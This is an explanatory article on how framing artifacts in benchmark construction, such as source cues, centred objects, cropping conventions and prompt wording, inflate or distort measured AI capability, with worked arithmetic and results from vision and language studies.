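# How framing artifacts in benchmark construction inflate measured AI capability

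## How a benchmark score can rise without the skill it is meant to measure

Researchers test software that detects false news on the "Fake and Real News" corpus, which contains 21,417 genuine articles from a single newswire and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the newswire's name in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program can therefore classify nearly all the articles correctly by checking for that name, without assessing whether anything in them is true.

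A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models (trained AI systems, from small classifiers to large language models). Its intended skill is the ability people take its score to measure, which for this corpus is judging whether an article is true. A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without the intended skill. Many shortcuts come from choices made by the people who assemble the items, such as where to point the camera, how tightly to crop, how to word a question, which wrong answers to offer and how much of a program to show. These choices leave regularities in the finished set. Such a regularity is a framing artifact if it changes how hard the items are or hints at the answer. The newswire's name became a framing artifact because the genuine articles all came from one agency.

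Psychologists met the same problem in human testing and call it a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) defines as whether a test measures what its makers intend. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, 27% of those benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers took what was easy to collect. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" when stray clues in a task's format let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. Framing can also lower a model's score, just as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make good students look ignorant.

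### Memorised items, background knowledge and prompt wording

Contamination, in which a model's training data includes test items and their answers, is one of three effects that are easy to confuse with framing artifacts. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checks for it by searching the web for each question together with its answer. It flags an item only if a page contains the item itself, since a page that merely contains the relevant fact would not allow exact memorisation. By this measure, 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, is online, and models tend to score higher on contaminated items. Writing new items by the same method removes the advantage of having memorised the old ones, but the new items will still contain any framing artifact that the method produces.

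Real background knowledge is harder to separate from the skill being tested. Messick gives the example of a reading test whose passage some readers already know well. Their knowledge is also true outside the test, unlike the near-perfect link between one agency's name and the truth of an article, which exists only inside the corpus. Recalling the passage is still a shortcut on a reading test, but it would be the intended skill on a test of literary knowledge. What counts as irrelevant therefore depends on what people want the score to mean, and Messick calls that question "tricky and contentious".

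Prompt wording also affects a model's answers. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 percentage points in accuracy from changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewords problems while keeping their meaning, and reports the worst and best accuracy alongside the usual figure. In experiments like these, the correct answers stay the same while the model's accuracy rises or falls. Wording becomes a framing artifact when a pattern across the items correlates with the answer or the difficulty, for instance if nearly all the questions whose answer is "yes" open with the same phrase.

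### The shortcut floor

The size of the inflation follows from a little arithmetic. Let g be the chance level, the expected score of uniform random guessing: 0.25 for questions with four options, such as those of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Suppose that a share s of the items has a shortcut leading to the right answer. A model with none of the intended skill, which uses every shortcut and guesses on the other items, can expect to score

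F = s + (1 − s)g

This is the shortcut floor. Now give the model the intended skill on a share k of the items. It answers those correctly, and on the remaining 1 − k it falls back on shortcuts and guesses, which succeed at the rate F. Its accuracy A is then

A = k + (1 − k)F = F + (1 − F)k

and solving for k gives

k = (A − F) / (1 − F)

If there are no shortcuts, F equals g and the last line becomes the ordinary correction for chance, (A − g)/(1 − g). *MuseBench* (2026), which tests the understanding of audiovisual art, and *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, both apply this correction to each item separately because their items differ in how easy they are to guess.

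Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark where chance is 25% and 30% of the items have a shortcut. Correcting for chance alone gives (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 47%, as the share of items on which the model has the skill. But a model without the skill could score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.475 by using the shortcut where there is one and guessing elsewhere. Correcting for this shortcut floor gives (0.60 − 0.475)/0.525, or 24%, about half the first estimate.

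The estimate of 24% depends on two assumptions. The first is independence, meaning that the model has the skill as often on items with a shortcut as on items without one. The second is that the model uses every shortcut available. Both will usually be somewhat wrong. The 47% is the share of items that the model answers by skill, by shortcut or by both. Shortcuts can account for at most 30 points of it, so the skill covers between 17% and 47% of the items. It covers 17% if the model answers every shortcut item by the shortcut alone, and 47% if the model would have answered all of those items by skill anyway. If independence holds but the model uses only half of the shortcuts, the estimate is 37%. Correcting for chance alone always gives the top of the range.

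The model of guessing is also crude. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) traces the classical correction to the premise that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options, and shows how partial knowledge violates it. Someone who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option items, and then guesses, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong. The correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, which leaves 1⅔ points instead of the zero the premise predicts. Similarly, if one option in every four-option item is visibly absurd, a model with no skill can rule it out and score 33% instead of 25%, the same gain as from a complete shortcut on one item in nine. An estimate of s therefore has to count each such hint as a fraction of a complete shortcut. Researchers estimate s mostly through partial-input tests, which run a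 benchmark with some necessary part, such as the question, removed.

### Traces of construction in image datasets

The way a computer-vision dataset is built leaves patterns that a program can detect. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called Name That Dataset. They sampled 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. To try to remove the effect of scene choice, they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five of the datasets. The classifier still identified the source of 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between datasets. For example, Caltech-101 favoured side views and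 ImageNet favoured racing cars.

In the same paper, Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks images with cars above images without, fell from 53.4% on the home dataset to 27.5% on the others. They attributed some of the drop to the datasets rather than to bad learning, because no reasonable program will recognise a family saloon from the side if its dataset in effect defines a car as the rear of a racing car.

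Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, tested whether a program can name the object in a picture from a piece too small to show it. They cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the centre of every image in nine datasets. Many of the patches look blank to a person. A classifier trained on patches beat chance on all nine datasets, though by very different margins. Its accuracy was 7.6% on PASCAL, a collection of varied photographs, where chance was 5.3%. On COIL-100, which shows a hundred household objects photographed in a laboratory, its accuracy was 70.6% and chance was 1%.

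The COIL-100 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the dataset's makers had removed the backgrounds. A central patch therefore shows the object's surface, and colour or texture may legitimately help to tell one household object from another. NEC Animals, another laboratory set, provides a cleaner test because its images keep their uniform background. Model and Shamir took the patch from the bottom right corner of these images, where no part of the object appears, and the classifier was right 33.7% of the time, against a chance level of 1.7%. They suspect that photographers shot each object in a single session, so that slight differences in lighting or in the temperature of the camera's sensor marked out the class. Another test supports this explanation. Classifiers that used patches to tell cars from animals were 63% to 73% accurate within one dataset but only about 50% accurate,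 no better than chance, on patches from any other dataset, so they had not learned to recognise cars.

Image collections have become larger and more varied, but a neural network can still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three collections of between 12 million and a billion images that their makers meant to be broad. A modern neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of images it had not seen before, against a chance level of 33.3%. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He trained the network on three sets drawn at random from YFCC alone. It could memorise the training images but stayed at chance on new ones. Differences in file compression do not explain much of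 the result, since the network still reached 68.4% when every image was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what information the network was using. They removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier on each version. Their baseline figure is slightly lower because their training runs were shorter.

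| What remained of each image | Share of sources named correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (chance level) | 33.3% |

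The traces therefore appear in nearly everything a picture contains, and several can be linked to identifiable decisions. YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, has many people and outdoor scenes, and its images are darker. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, often a single product on a plain background. Zeng and colleagues think this may be because its makers filtered for pictures that resemble those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object each.

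### From a trace to an inflated score

Every item in an ordinary benchmark has the same source, so a program gains nothing there by recognizing where an image came from. Traces of the source can raise a score only if they vary with the correct answer. They do in the fake-news corpus, because its true and fake articles are in effect two datasets joined together, and a classifier can separate them by recognizing which dataset each article came from. Verma trained one classifier on only the subject label of each article ("worldnews", for instance). It scored a perfect 1.000 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, because genuine and fake articles share no subject labels.

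A trace in the data inflates a score only if the model uses it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcut opportunities, which lie in the data, from the decision rule a model learns. In its toy task, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. A program could separate them by shape, location or the number of white pixels, and testing it on images made the same way would not show which rule it used. A small fully connected network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network would not have taken that shortcut, because its design makes it respond to a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears. Model and Shamir's blank-patch experiment does not show whether a recogniser trained on whole images relies on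 the same cues, because they trained their classifier on patches.

A score that barely drops when a trace is deleted may still be inflated, because other traces can remain. When Verma removed the subject labels, the newswire's name and the duplicate articles, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, but the newswire's house style still separated the classes. On LIAR, an independently built set of short fact-checked claims, the models trained on this corpus ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance. The move from full articles to single claims may explain some of that collapse, but the result is hard to reconcile with the models having learned to judge truth.

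All of these classifiers learned from labelled examples in the dataset they later exploited. Large language models are often tested on a benchmark without such training, so a quirk peculiar to one dataset, like the temperature of a camera sensor, may not help them at all. The shortcuts that matter for these models are ones they can use without first learning from the dataset's examples, such as picking the option that looks unlike the others.

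## Test images with the object in the centre

Centre bias is the tendency of objects in datasets, and of models' attention, to lie near the middle of the image. Photographed objects tend to be central in almost every collection because people point the camera at whatever interests them. A model can therefore learn this pattern without training on the benchmark itself. When a benchmark's photographs have this bias, a model can score well while missing much of what lies near the edges.

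### Why the subject ends up in the middle

Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, attribute the habit of centring objects in photographs to human vision and taste. Only a small area of the retina gives sharp vision, so people turn towards what matters to them, and they also find pictures with a central subject more pleasing. According to *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes*, the rules of composition also lead photographers to centre their subjects. The same paper describes an experiment in which observers kept looking towards the centre of images whose content lay mostly to one side. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* suggests that viewers learn to look there from the pictures they see every day.

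To show the bias in data, Szabó and Horváth mapped object positions in MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with a marked box around each object. One set of maps is based on the centre points of the boxes and another on the area they cover. Both peak in the middle of the frame, and objects seldom appear around the edges, even though a typical picture contains several objects.

ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image classifiers, also tends to have the object in the centre. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) gave each ImageNet class two scores. The centre score is the average of 1 − d over the objects in the class, where d is the horizontal or vertical distance from the object's centre to the image's centre, whichever is larger. The size score is the average share of the image that the object's box fills. Most classes had high centre scores, and the average object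 filled about half the image. "Toyshop" scored highest on both, while "volleyball" had the least centred objects and "balance beam" the smallest. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier class and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face.

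### How a network comes to depend on position

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. The weights are the same everywhere, so when an object moves, the filter's response moves with it. If the network then averages the responses over the whole image, its answer should not depend on where the object is. This property, called shift invariance, often fails in practice, but it kept the convolutional network from learning location in the toy task with stars and moons.

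One cause is that most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros where a filter hangs over the edge of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed an identical patch in the top left or bottom right of an image, and a network with a single filter learned to tell the two cases apart perfectly. With this padding, some of the filter's weights never touch the outermost pixels, so the filter can learn to respond to the patch in only one of the corners. In a deep network, zeros are added again at every layer and their influence spreads inwards. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still tell the two positions apart 128 pixels from the border, while no pixel in an ordinary ImageNet input, 224 pixels wide, is more than 112 pixels from a border.

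Networks trained for ordinary recognition also carry information about position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, froze two such networks and trained a small add-on to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their internal features. Its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.74 for one network and 0.93 for the other, compared with 0.01 when the add-on had only the raw image. Islam and colleagues name zero padding as the main source of the information. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, dispute this. They consider the add-on an unreliable measure and conclude that the pattern of position information comes mainly from training, regardless of the padding.

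A second cause is that networks shrink an image as they process it. Pooling layers summarise small neighbourhoods and the network keeps only some of the positions, so an object that moves by one pixel can fall differently on the coarser grid. Azulay and Weiss calculate that one common network shrinks its input by a factor of 60 in each direction, so an identical answer is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600. They found that training on randomly cropped pictures makes a network robust to the other shifts only for pictures like those in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer on the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time on the least typical. A benchmark of conventionally framed photographs will therefore make a network look more stable than it is.

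### Accuracy as the object nears the edge

In a fully controlled first experiment, Szabó and Horváth pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained convolutional networks to find and name them. Five networks trained on digits in the central 30% of the frame, and five on digits outside the central 70%. The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, roughly doubled when the networks trained at the edge were tested in the centre, but rose by a factor of about 16,000 when those trained in the centre were tested at the edge. The second ratio is so large partly because the starting loss was almost zero. Missing pixels cannot explain the failure, because no digit was cut off in any of the images.

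Szabó and Horváth then took 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and shifted each one by hand until the object touched the border, wrapping whatever left one side round to the other. VGG-16, an older network, classified 70.8% of the ordinary ImageNet test images correctly and 7% of the shifted ones. Two other networks fell from 72.1% to 5% and from 75.1% to 3%. Position alone probably did not cause all of this, because the comparison sets a small sample against the full test set and wrapping leaves a visible seam. They reply that small shifts also create a seam and changed the results only slightly, but a small shift leaves the seam near the border, and a large one can put it in the middle of the picture. On MS-COCO, where they shifted a randomly chosen object to the border of each test image, a detection network's average precision fell less steeply, from 33.6% to 15.6%.

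Two repairs recovered most of the loss. Retraining VGG-16 with large random shifts raised its accuracy on the shifted photographs to 62%, but lowered it by about four points on the ordinary ones. Filling the border with pixels from the opposite side instead of zeros gave 66%, with almost no loss on the ordinary photographs. This second repair suits the test unusually well because the test images also wrap round, whereas when a real camera turns, one strip of the scene leaves the view and a new strip enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested a network designed to ignore wrap-around shifts and found that a realistic shift of one pixel could still change its representation of the image noticeably in about 11% of cases.

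*Corner Cases* tests the effects of an object's position and size separately. Fatima and colleagues cut the objects out of ImageNet's validation images, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted each object back in the centre or the top right corner at three sizes. The table shows the accuracy of two networks when the object was pasted onto its own background.

| Object's share of the image | ConvNeXt, centre | ConvNeXt, corner | ResNet-50, centre | ResNet-50, corner |
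|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 62.2% | 56.8% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

Moving the object from the centre to the corner lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, with the largest drops for small objects. Shrinking it from a quarter of the image to a sixteenth lowered them by 20 points or more. A benchmark of large, centred objects is therefore easy mainly because the objects are large. The position effect seems to come more from the training pictures than from the network's design. When Fatima and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of examples from every combination of size, position and background, the gap between centre and corner for the smallest objects on their own backgrounds fell from 9 points to 1.5.

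### Centred and off-centre objects in CLIP-type models

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from captioned images. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and training makes the embeddings similar when the text is the image's caption. To classify an image, a user compares its embedding with those of several candidate descriptions. Many other systems contain a model of this type, so they can have the same weaknesses.

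*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such models on 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset about spatial relations. Each photograph shows an object on, under, or to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. The candidate answers to "What is in this image?" were the object, the piece of furniture, both of them (the correct answer) and an unrelated answer of matching length. The 105 photographs with the object on the furniture formed the centred group, and the other 313 formed the off-centre group. All 17 models scored lower on the off-centre group, by 17.5 to 56 points. The table shows a selection of the results, with B and L marking smaller and larger versions of a model.

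| Model | Gap in points | Centred | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.5 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP (512) | 27.5 | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.6 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.2 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14 (336) | 56.0 | 89.5% | 33.5% |

The smaller OpenCLIP model scored 10.5%, below the 25% expected from uniform guessing, so it systematically picked a wrong answer. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a photograph shows a chair with a pot beside it, and CLIP favours "a chair". The off-centre scores thus depend partly on the options offered, and would probably be higher if no option named the furniture alone.

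The two groups differ in more than the object's distance from the centre. A pot on a chair forms a single cluster with it, while a pot beside the chair stands apart and may appear at a different size. Chew and colleagues confirmed that objects "on" the furniture lay closer to the centre of the image, at an average distance of 6% of the diagonal, compared with 19% to 27% for the other positions. This measurement justifies the names of the groups, but it cannot show that position causes the gap.

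They built GRID for this by placing small pictures of single objects from three classification datasets on textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in a random cell of its outer ring. The object, its size and the kind of background stayed the same. On a seven-by-seven grid with the smallest objects, four models scored only 2 to 4.5 points higher in the centre than at the edge. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 scored 35.2% in the centre and 31.4% at the edge. Low scores leave less room for a gap, but the model's proportional loss was also smaller on GRID, at about a ninth of its accuracy compared with nearly half on What'sUp. Much of the What'sUp gap therefore probably comes from the arrangement, in which an off-centre object competes with a large piece of furniture.

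Another experiment casts doubt on whether the centre is the best position for these models. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, divided photographs into seven segments and blanked out all but one. With every segment in its original place, the middle one was the most useful for finding the matching caption, as expected from photographer bias. But when they moved each segment around the image, five of the seven were matched best by a CLIP-type model in the first or last position. The bias seems to come from captioned training data, or at least to grow with it. A ResNet-50 trained only to classify images was about equally accurate wherever the segment lay, unlike the ResNet-50 inside CLIP. These results disagree with GRID, perhaps because a long segment on a blank canvas is a different stimulus from a small object on a texture.

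### Where the off-centre object disappears

Chew and colleagues looked for the cause inside CLIP models that process an image as a set of square patches. In these models, an extra element called the summary token gathers information from the patches through attention, a form of pooling that takes a weighted average using weights computed for each image. The token's final state becomes the image's embedding, so information the token doesn't gather can't affect later comparisons with text.

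Their first piece of evidence comes from rewriting the embedding as a weighted mixture of words. If x is the image's embedding and the columns of C are the embeddings of many words, the method looks for non-negative weights w that minimise

‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the number of words small. For a photograph of a toy dog on a table, in the middle of the frame, the heaviest words included "dog" and "puppy". When the dog was near the edge, both words dropped out of the top of the list, while the furniture words remained. Maps of the attention weights suggest that information about the dog reached the patch tokens but was lost in pooling. In the last layer, the summary token drew mostly on the central object, while the patch tokens still drew on objects elsewhere.

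Those are a handful of examples, so a test that changes the pooling is stronger evidence. The summary token also gives some weight to itself. Chew and colleagues set that weight to zero and scaled up the patch weights proportionally to compensate. Across the four models they tried, accuracy on What'sUp rose by an average of 8.9 points for off-centre objects and about 4.6 points for centred ones, so the average gap narrowed only from 36 points to 32. On GRID the gap hardly changed, from 3.45 to 3.43. The change makes the embedding more informative, but it does not shift weight from central patches to outer ones, and the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that pooling causes the bias.

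The other remedy uses a separate detection program to find the objects and draw red boxes around them in the picture, which tends to pull a model's attention there. Across the 17 models, off-centre accuracy on What'sUp rose by 7.7 points on average, and by 40 points for one version of EVA02. Four models got worse, including OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, which lost 10.1 points, and NegCLIP, a variant trained to notice finer detail, which lost 8.5. The average gap between centred and off-centre accuracy fell from 37 points to 22, but nearly half of that narrowing came from a drop in accuracy on centred objects. On GRID, the boxes lowered accuracy everywhere and widened the average gap from 3.45 points to 4.8.

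### How the mix of images changes the score

A centred object does not give the answer away, except in tasks where the answer is itself a location and a guess at the middle will often be right. It makes the item easier. The shortcut floor therefore does not apply here, and the inflation follows from a weighted average instead. If a share p of the test images are centred, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 can expect to score

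S = 0.876p + 0.460(1 − p)

on photographs like those in What'sUp. A test with 90% centred objects would report about 83%, and a test with half of them centred about 67%. What'sUp itself, where a quarter are centred, gives 56%. The model is the same in all three cases.

The mix can also reverse a ranking. On centred photographs alone, SigLIP beats OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 97.1% to 94.2%. On an even mix, CLIP leads 85.5% to 83.4%. Both leads are small, and the first is only three photographs out of 105, but leaderboard places often depend on differences this small.

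With the GRID figures for OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the same change of mix lowers the score by only 1.5 points, from 34.8% to 33.3%. The 16-point inflation applies to scenes where the object has a prominent neighbour, and it nearly disappears for isolated objects of fixed size.

### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept images usually join a vision network to a language model. Two studies measured how the accuracy of these models varies with an object's position in the image, and neither found that accuracy was generally higher when the object was in the centre.

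Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, arranged nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked models whether any of them matched a caption. For each of 10,000 captions, they put the matching picture in each of the nine cells in turn. Every grid contained a match, so the correct answer was always yes, and overall accuracy partly reflects a model's tendency to answer yes. That tendency does not explain differences in accuracy between cells.

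| Model | Centre cell | Lowest cell | Highest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 91.6% | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.7% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.8% | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 65.9% | 65.9% | 77.8% |

The centre was the best cell for one model and the worst, or equal worst, for two. Zhu and colleagues also compared the vision network's output with the caption and found that they matched about equally well in every cell. They attribute the differences between cells to the language model, which reads the patches in sequence, so earlier patches cannot use information from later ones. This is compatible with the pooling account of CLIP, because these chat models pass the patches to the language model, and the patches retain information about off-centre objects.

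Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, found the reverse of centre bias, with all seven models they compared doing better on objects in the surrounding area than on objects in the middle. The result means little for naming objects, because accuracy was between 2% and 7% and some of the differences were hundredths of a percentage point. Naming the direction of an arrow gives better evidence, because accuracy was 1 to 9 points higher in the surrounding area. LLaMA3.2-11B-V, for instance, scored 35.9% there and 27.2% in the middle. Both comparisons cover mostly small, open models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest chat models of late 2026 may behave differently. The evidence so far supports testing a chat model with objects at several positions, but it doesn't support assuming that centred objects inflate the model's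 score.

### When a centred test is a fair test

Users also centre their subjects, which is an argument for centred benchmarks. If nine in ten of the photographs that people upload to a service have the object in the middle, 83% is the right forecast for OpenCLIP, and a balanced test would understate how well it will perform. Position can also be evidence of what an object is. Kayhan and van Gemert note that the sky tends to be at the top of a photograph and a sofa at the bottom. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to ignore position may lower its accuracy on photographs with the usual bias. When Szabó and Horváth retrained three networks on shifted images, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by 4 to 6 points, though the seams may have contributed.

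This defence works if the score is used to predict performance on photographs framed in the same way. It does not support a claim that the model recognises objects wherever they appear, which is how people tend to interpret object recognition scores. A pedestrian about to step into the road may be at the edge of a self-driving car's camera image, and Szabó and Horváth give collision prevention as a case where objects at the edge may matter most. Even in a carefully framed photograph, a user may ask about something beside the main subject.

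Reporting accuracy separately for each position would let both kinds of user weight the figures by the mix of images they expect. The breakdown would also have to include object size. A distant pedestrian at the edge of the frame is both small and off-centre, and in *Corner Cases* accuracy fell most for small objects when they were moved to the corner.

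## Cropping and zoom

A classifier takes images of one fixed size. For networks trained on ImageNet, the usual way to fit a photograph to that size is to resize it until its short side is 256 pixels, then crop it to the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) traces this convention to AlexNet, a 2012 network.

This recipe keeps 77% of the area of a square photograph, 51% of one with sides in the ratio 3:2, and 43% of one in the 16:9 shape common on phones. It therefore relies on the object being near the middle, where photographers tend to put it. It also relies on the object being small enough to fit in the crop and large enough to stay clear after resizing. An object a tenth as wide as the photograph's short side ends up about 26 pixels wide, however sharp the original was.

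### The 324-crop study

Taesiri and colleagues measured how much a different crop could change a classifier's answer. They resized each image so that its short side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each length they cut out nine squares of 224 by 224 pixels, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid, and filled any missing area with black. This produced 324 versions of each image, ranging from the whole picture at a tiny size to a close-up spanning about a fifth of its short side.

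Six classifiers, from AlexNet to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, labeled every version of each image. The images came from ImageNet, scored with both its original labels and a corrected set, and from four harder collections. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain photographs that are difficult for classifiers.

With the standard crop, AlexNet labelled 56% of ImageNet images correctly. For 90% of the images, it gave the right label on at least one of the 324 versions. ViT-B/32 had the best result, 98.9%, when either the original or the corrected label counted as right. Zooming in helped more often than zooming out. ResNet-50 needed a zoomed-in version for 7.6% of ImageNet images and a zoomed-out one for 0.4%. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved since 2012 largely by learning where to zoom, rather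 than by labelling the zoomed region more accurately.

### What the answer key contributes

AlexNet could not have scored 90% without the labels, because an image counted as correct if any of its 324 crops produced the right answer. With 1,000 possible labels, 324 different random guesses would include the right one for 32.4% of images. ImageNet-A has only 200 labels, so 324 guesses could cover them all and score 100%. If the guesses could repeat, the figures would be about 28% and 80%. ResNet-50 reached 66.7% on ImageNet-A, which is worse than random guessing with the same number of tries, presumably because a network tends to repeat its mistakes from one crop to the next.

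Random guessing is also too weak a comparison for ImageNet, because a network that has narrowed the options to a few similar labels will hit the right one in far fewer tries. Another experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, which masked the main object in each ImageNet picture, is a better control. AlexNet labelled 3.7% of the masked pictures correctly with the standard crop and 22% with the best available crop. Choosing crops by the answer key therefore produces many correct answers even when the main object is hidden and zooming in can't reveal it.

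To rule out lucky guesses, the study reduced the number of crops to 36. AlexNet still reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for guessing. However, the study used the answer key to select the 36 crops for each network and dataset, and again to pick the best crop for each image. The result therefore rules out blind luck but doesn't measure how well AlexNet would do without the key.

Two other results come closer to that. One comes from averaging a network's predictions over many zoomed-in crops, and the other from averaging over ten ordinary crops, an older method that uses the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

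| Classifier | Standard crop | Best of 324, chosen by answer key | Average of zoomed-in crops | Average of ten ordinary crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 90.0% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 95.3% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 96.8% | 77.3% | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 96.8% | 74.5% | 77.0% |

AlexNet gained 34 points when the correct labels were used to choose the crops, and at most 3 when they were not. A better way of choosing crops might recover more, but it would have to locate the object, which is part of recognising it. The study shows that the crop often determines whether a classifier is right, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that AlexNet's features were nearly good enough and lacked only the right zoom.

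### ImageNet-A and the limits of a hard benchmark

On ImageNet-A, applying one crop setting to every image can raise accuracy substantially, without using an answer key to pick the best crop for each image. Taesiri and colleagues report in their introduction that enlarging each image and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Their main table gives 0.21% for the standard crop, a rerun with different software versions gave 0.17%, and a different ResNet-50 in another of their experiments scored 0.00%. These baselines amount to between zero and about 16 correct answers on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, and the gain is over 14 points from any of them.

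The baseline is so low because the benchmark kept only images that ResNet-50 classifiers had got wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs from websites and ran the classifiers on ten crops of each. They removed a photograph if a classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. Any crop outside those ten gives ResNet-50 another attempt at images selected for its failures, so some of the 14-point gain would probably have appeared whatever the new crop showed.

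Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other networks gained too. When Taesiri and colleagues took the most confident answer across zoomed-in crops, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 2.7% to 11.6% and ViT-B/32's from 9.6% to 24.7%. They also compared the nine crop positions, using the answer key to choose the best zoom at each. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but by only 1 to 5 points on the other collections. The gap on ImageNet may be small because its objects are large enough that an off-centre crop still shows part of them.

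Clutter is another likely reason zooming helps. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that the makers of ImageNet-A removed pictures of multiple objects by hand. Yet when Taesiri and colleagues counted objects with a detection program, they still found more per image in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet.

These results make progress on ImageNet-A hard to interpret. With zooming, ViT-B/32 scored 24.7%, slightly above the 24.1% that Taesiri and colleagues quote for a network specially trained to be robust. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe scored 16.6% with the standard crop, about as much as the older version scored with zooming. That score does not show whether the newer version is better at recognising unusual objects or at ignoring clutter. Zooming raised the newer version's score by a further 13 points, so the choice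 of crop still mattered.

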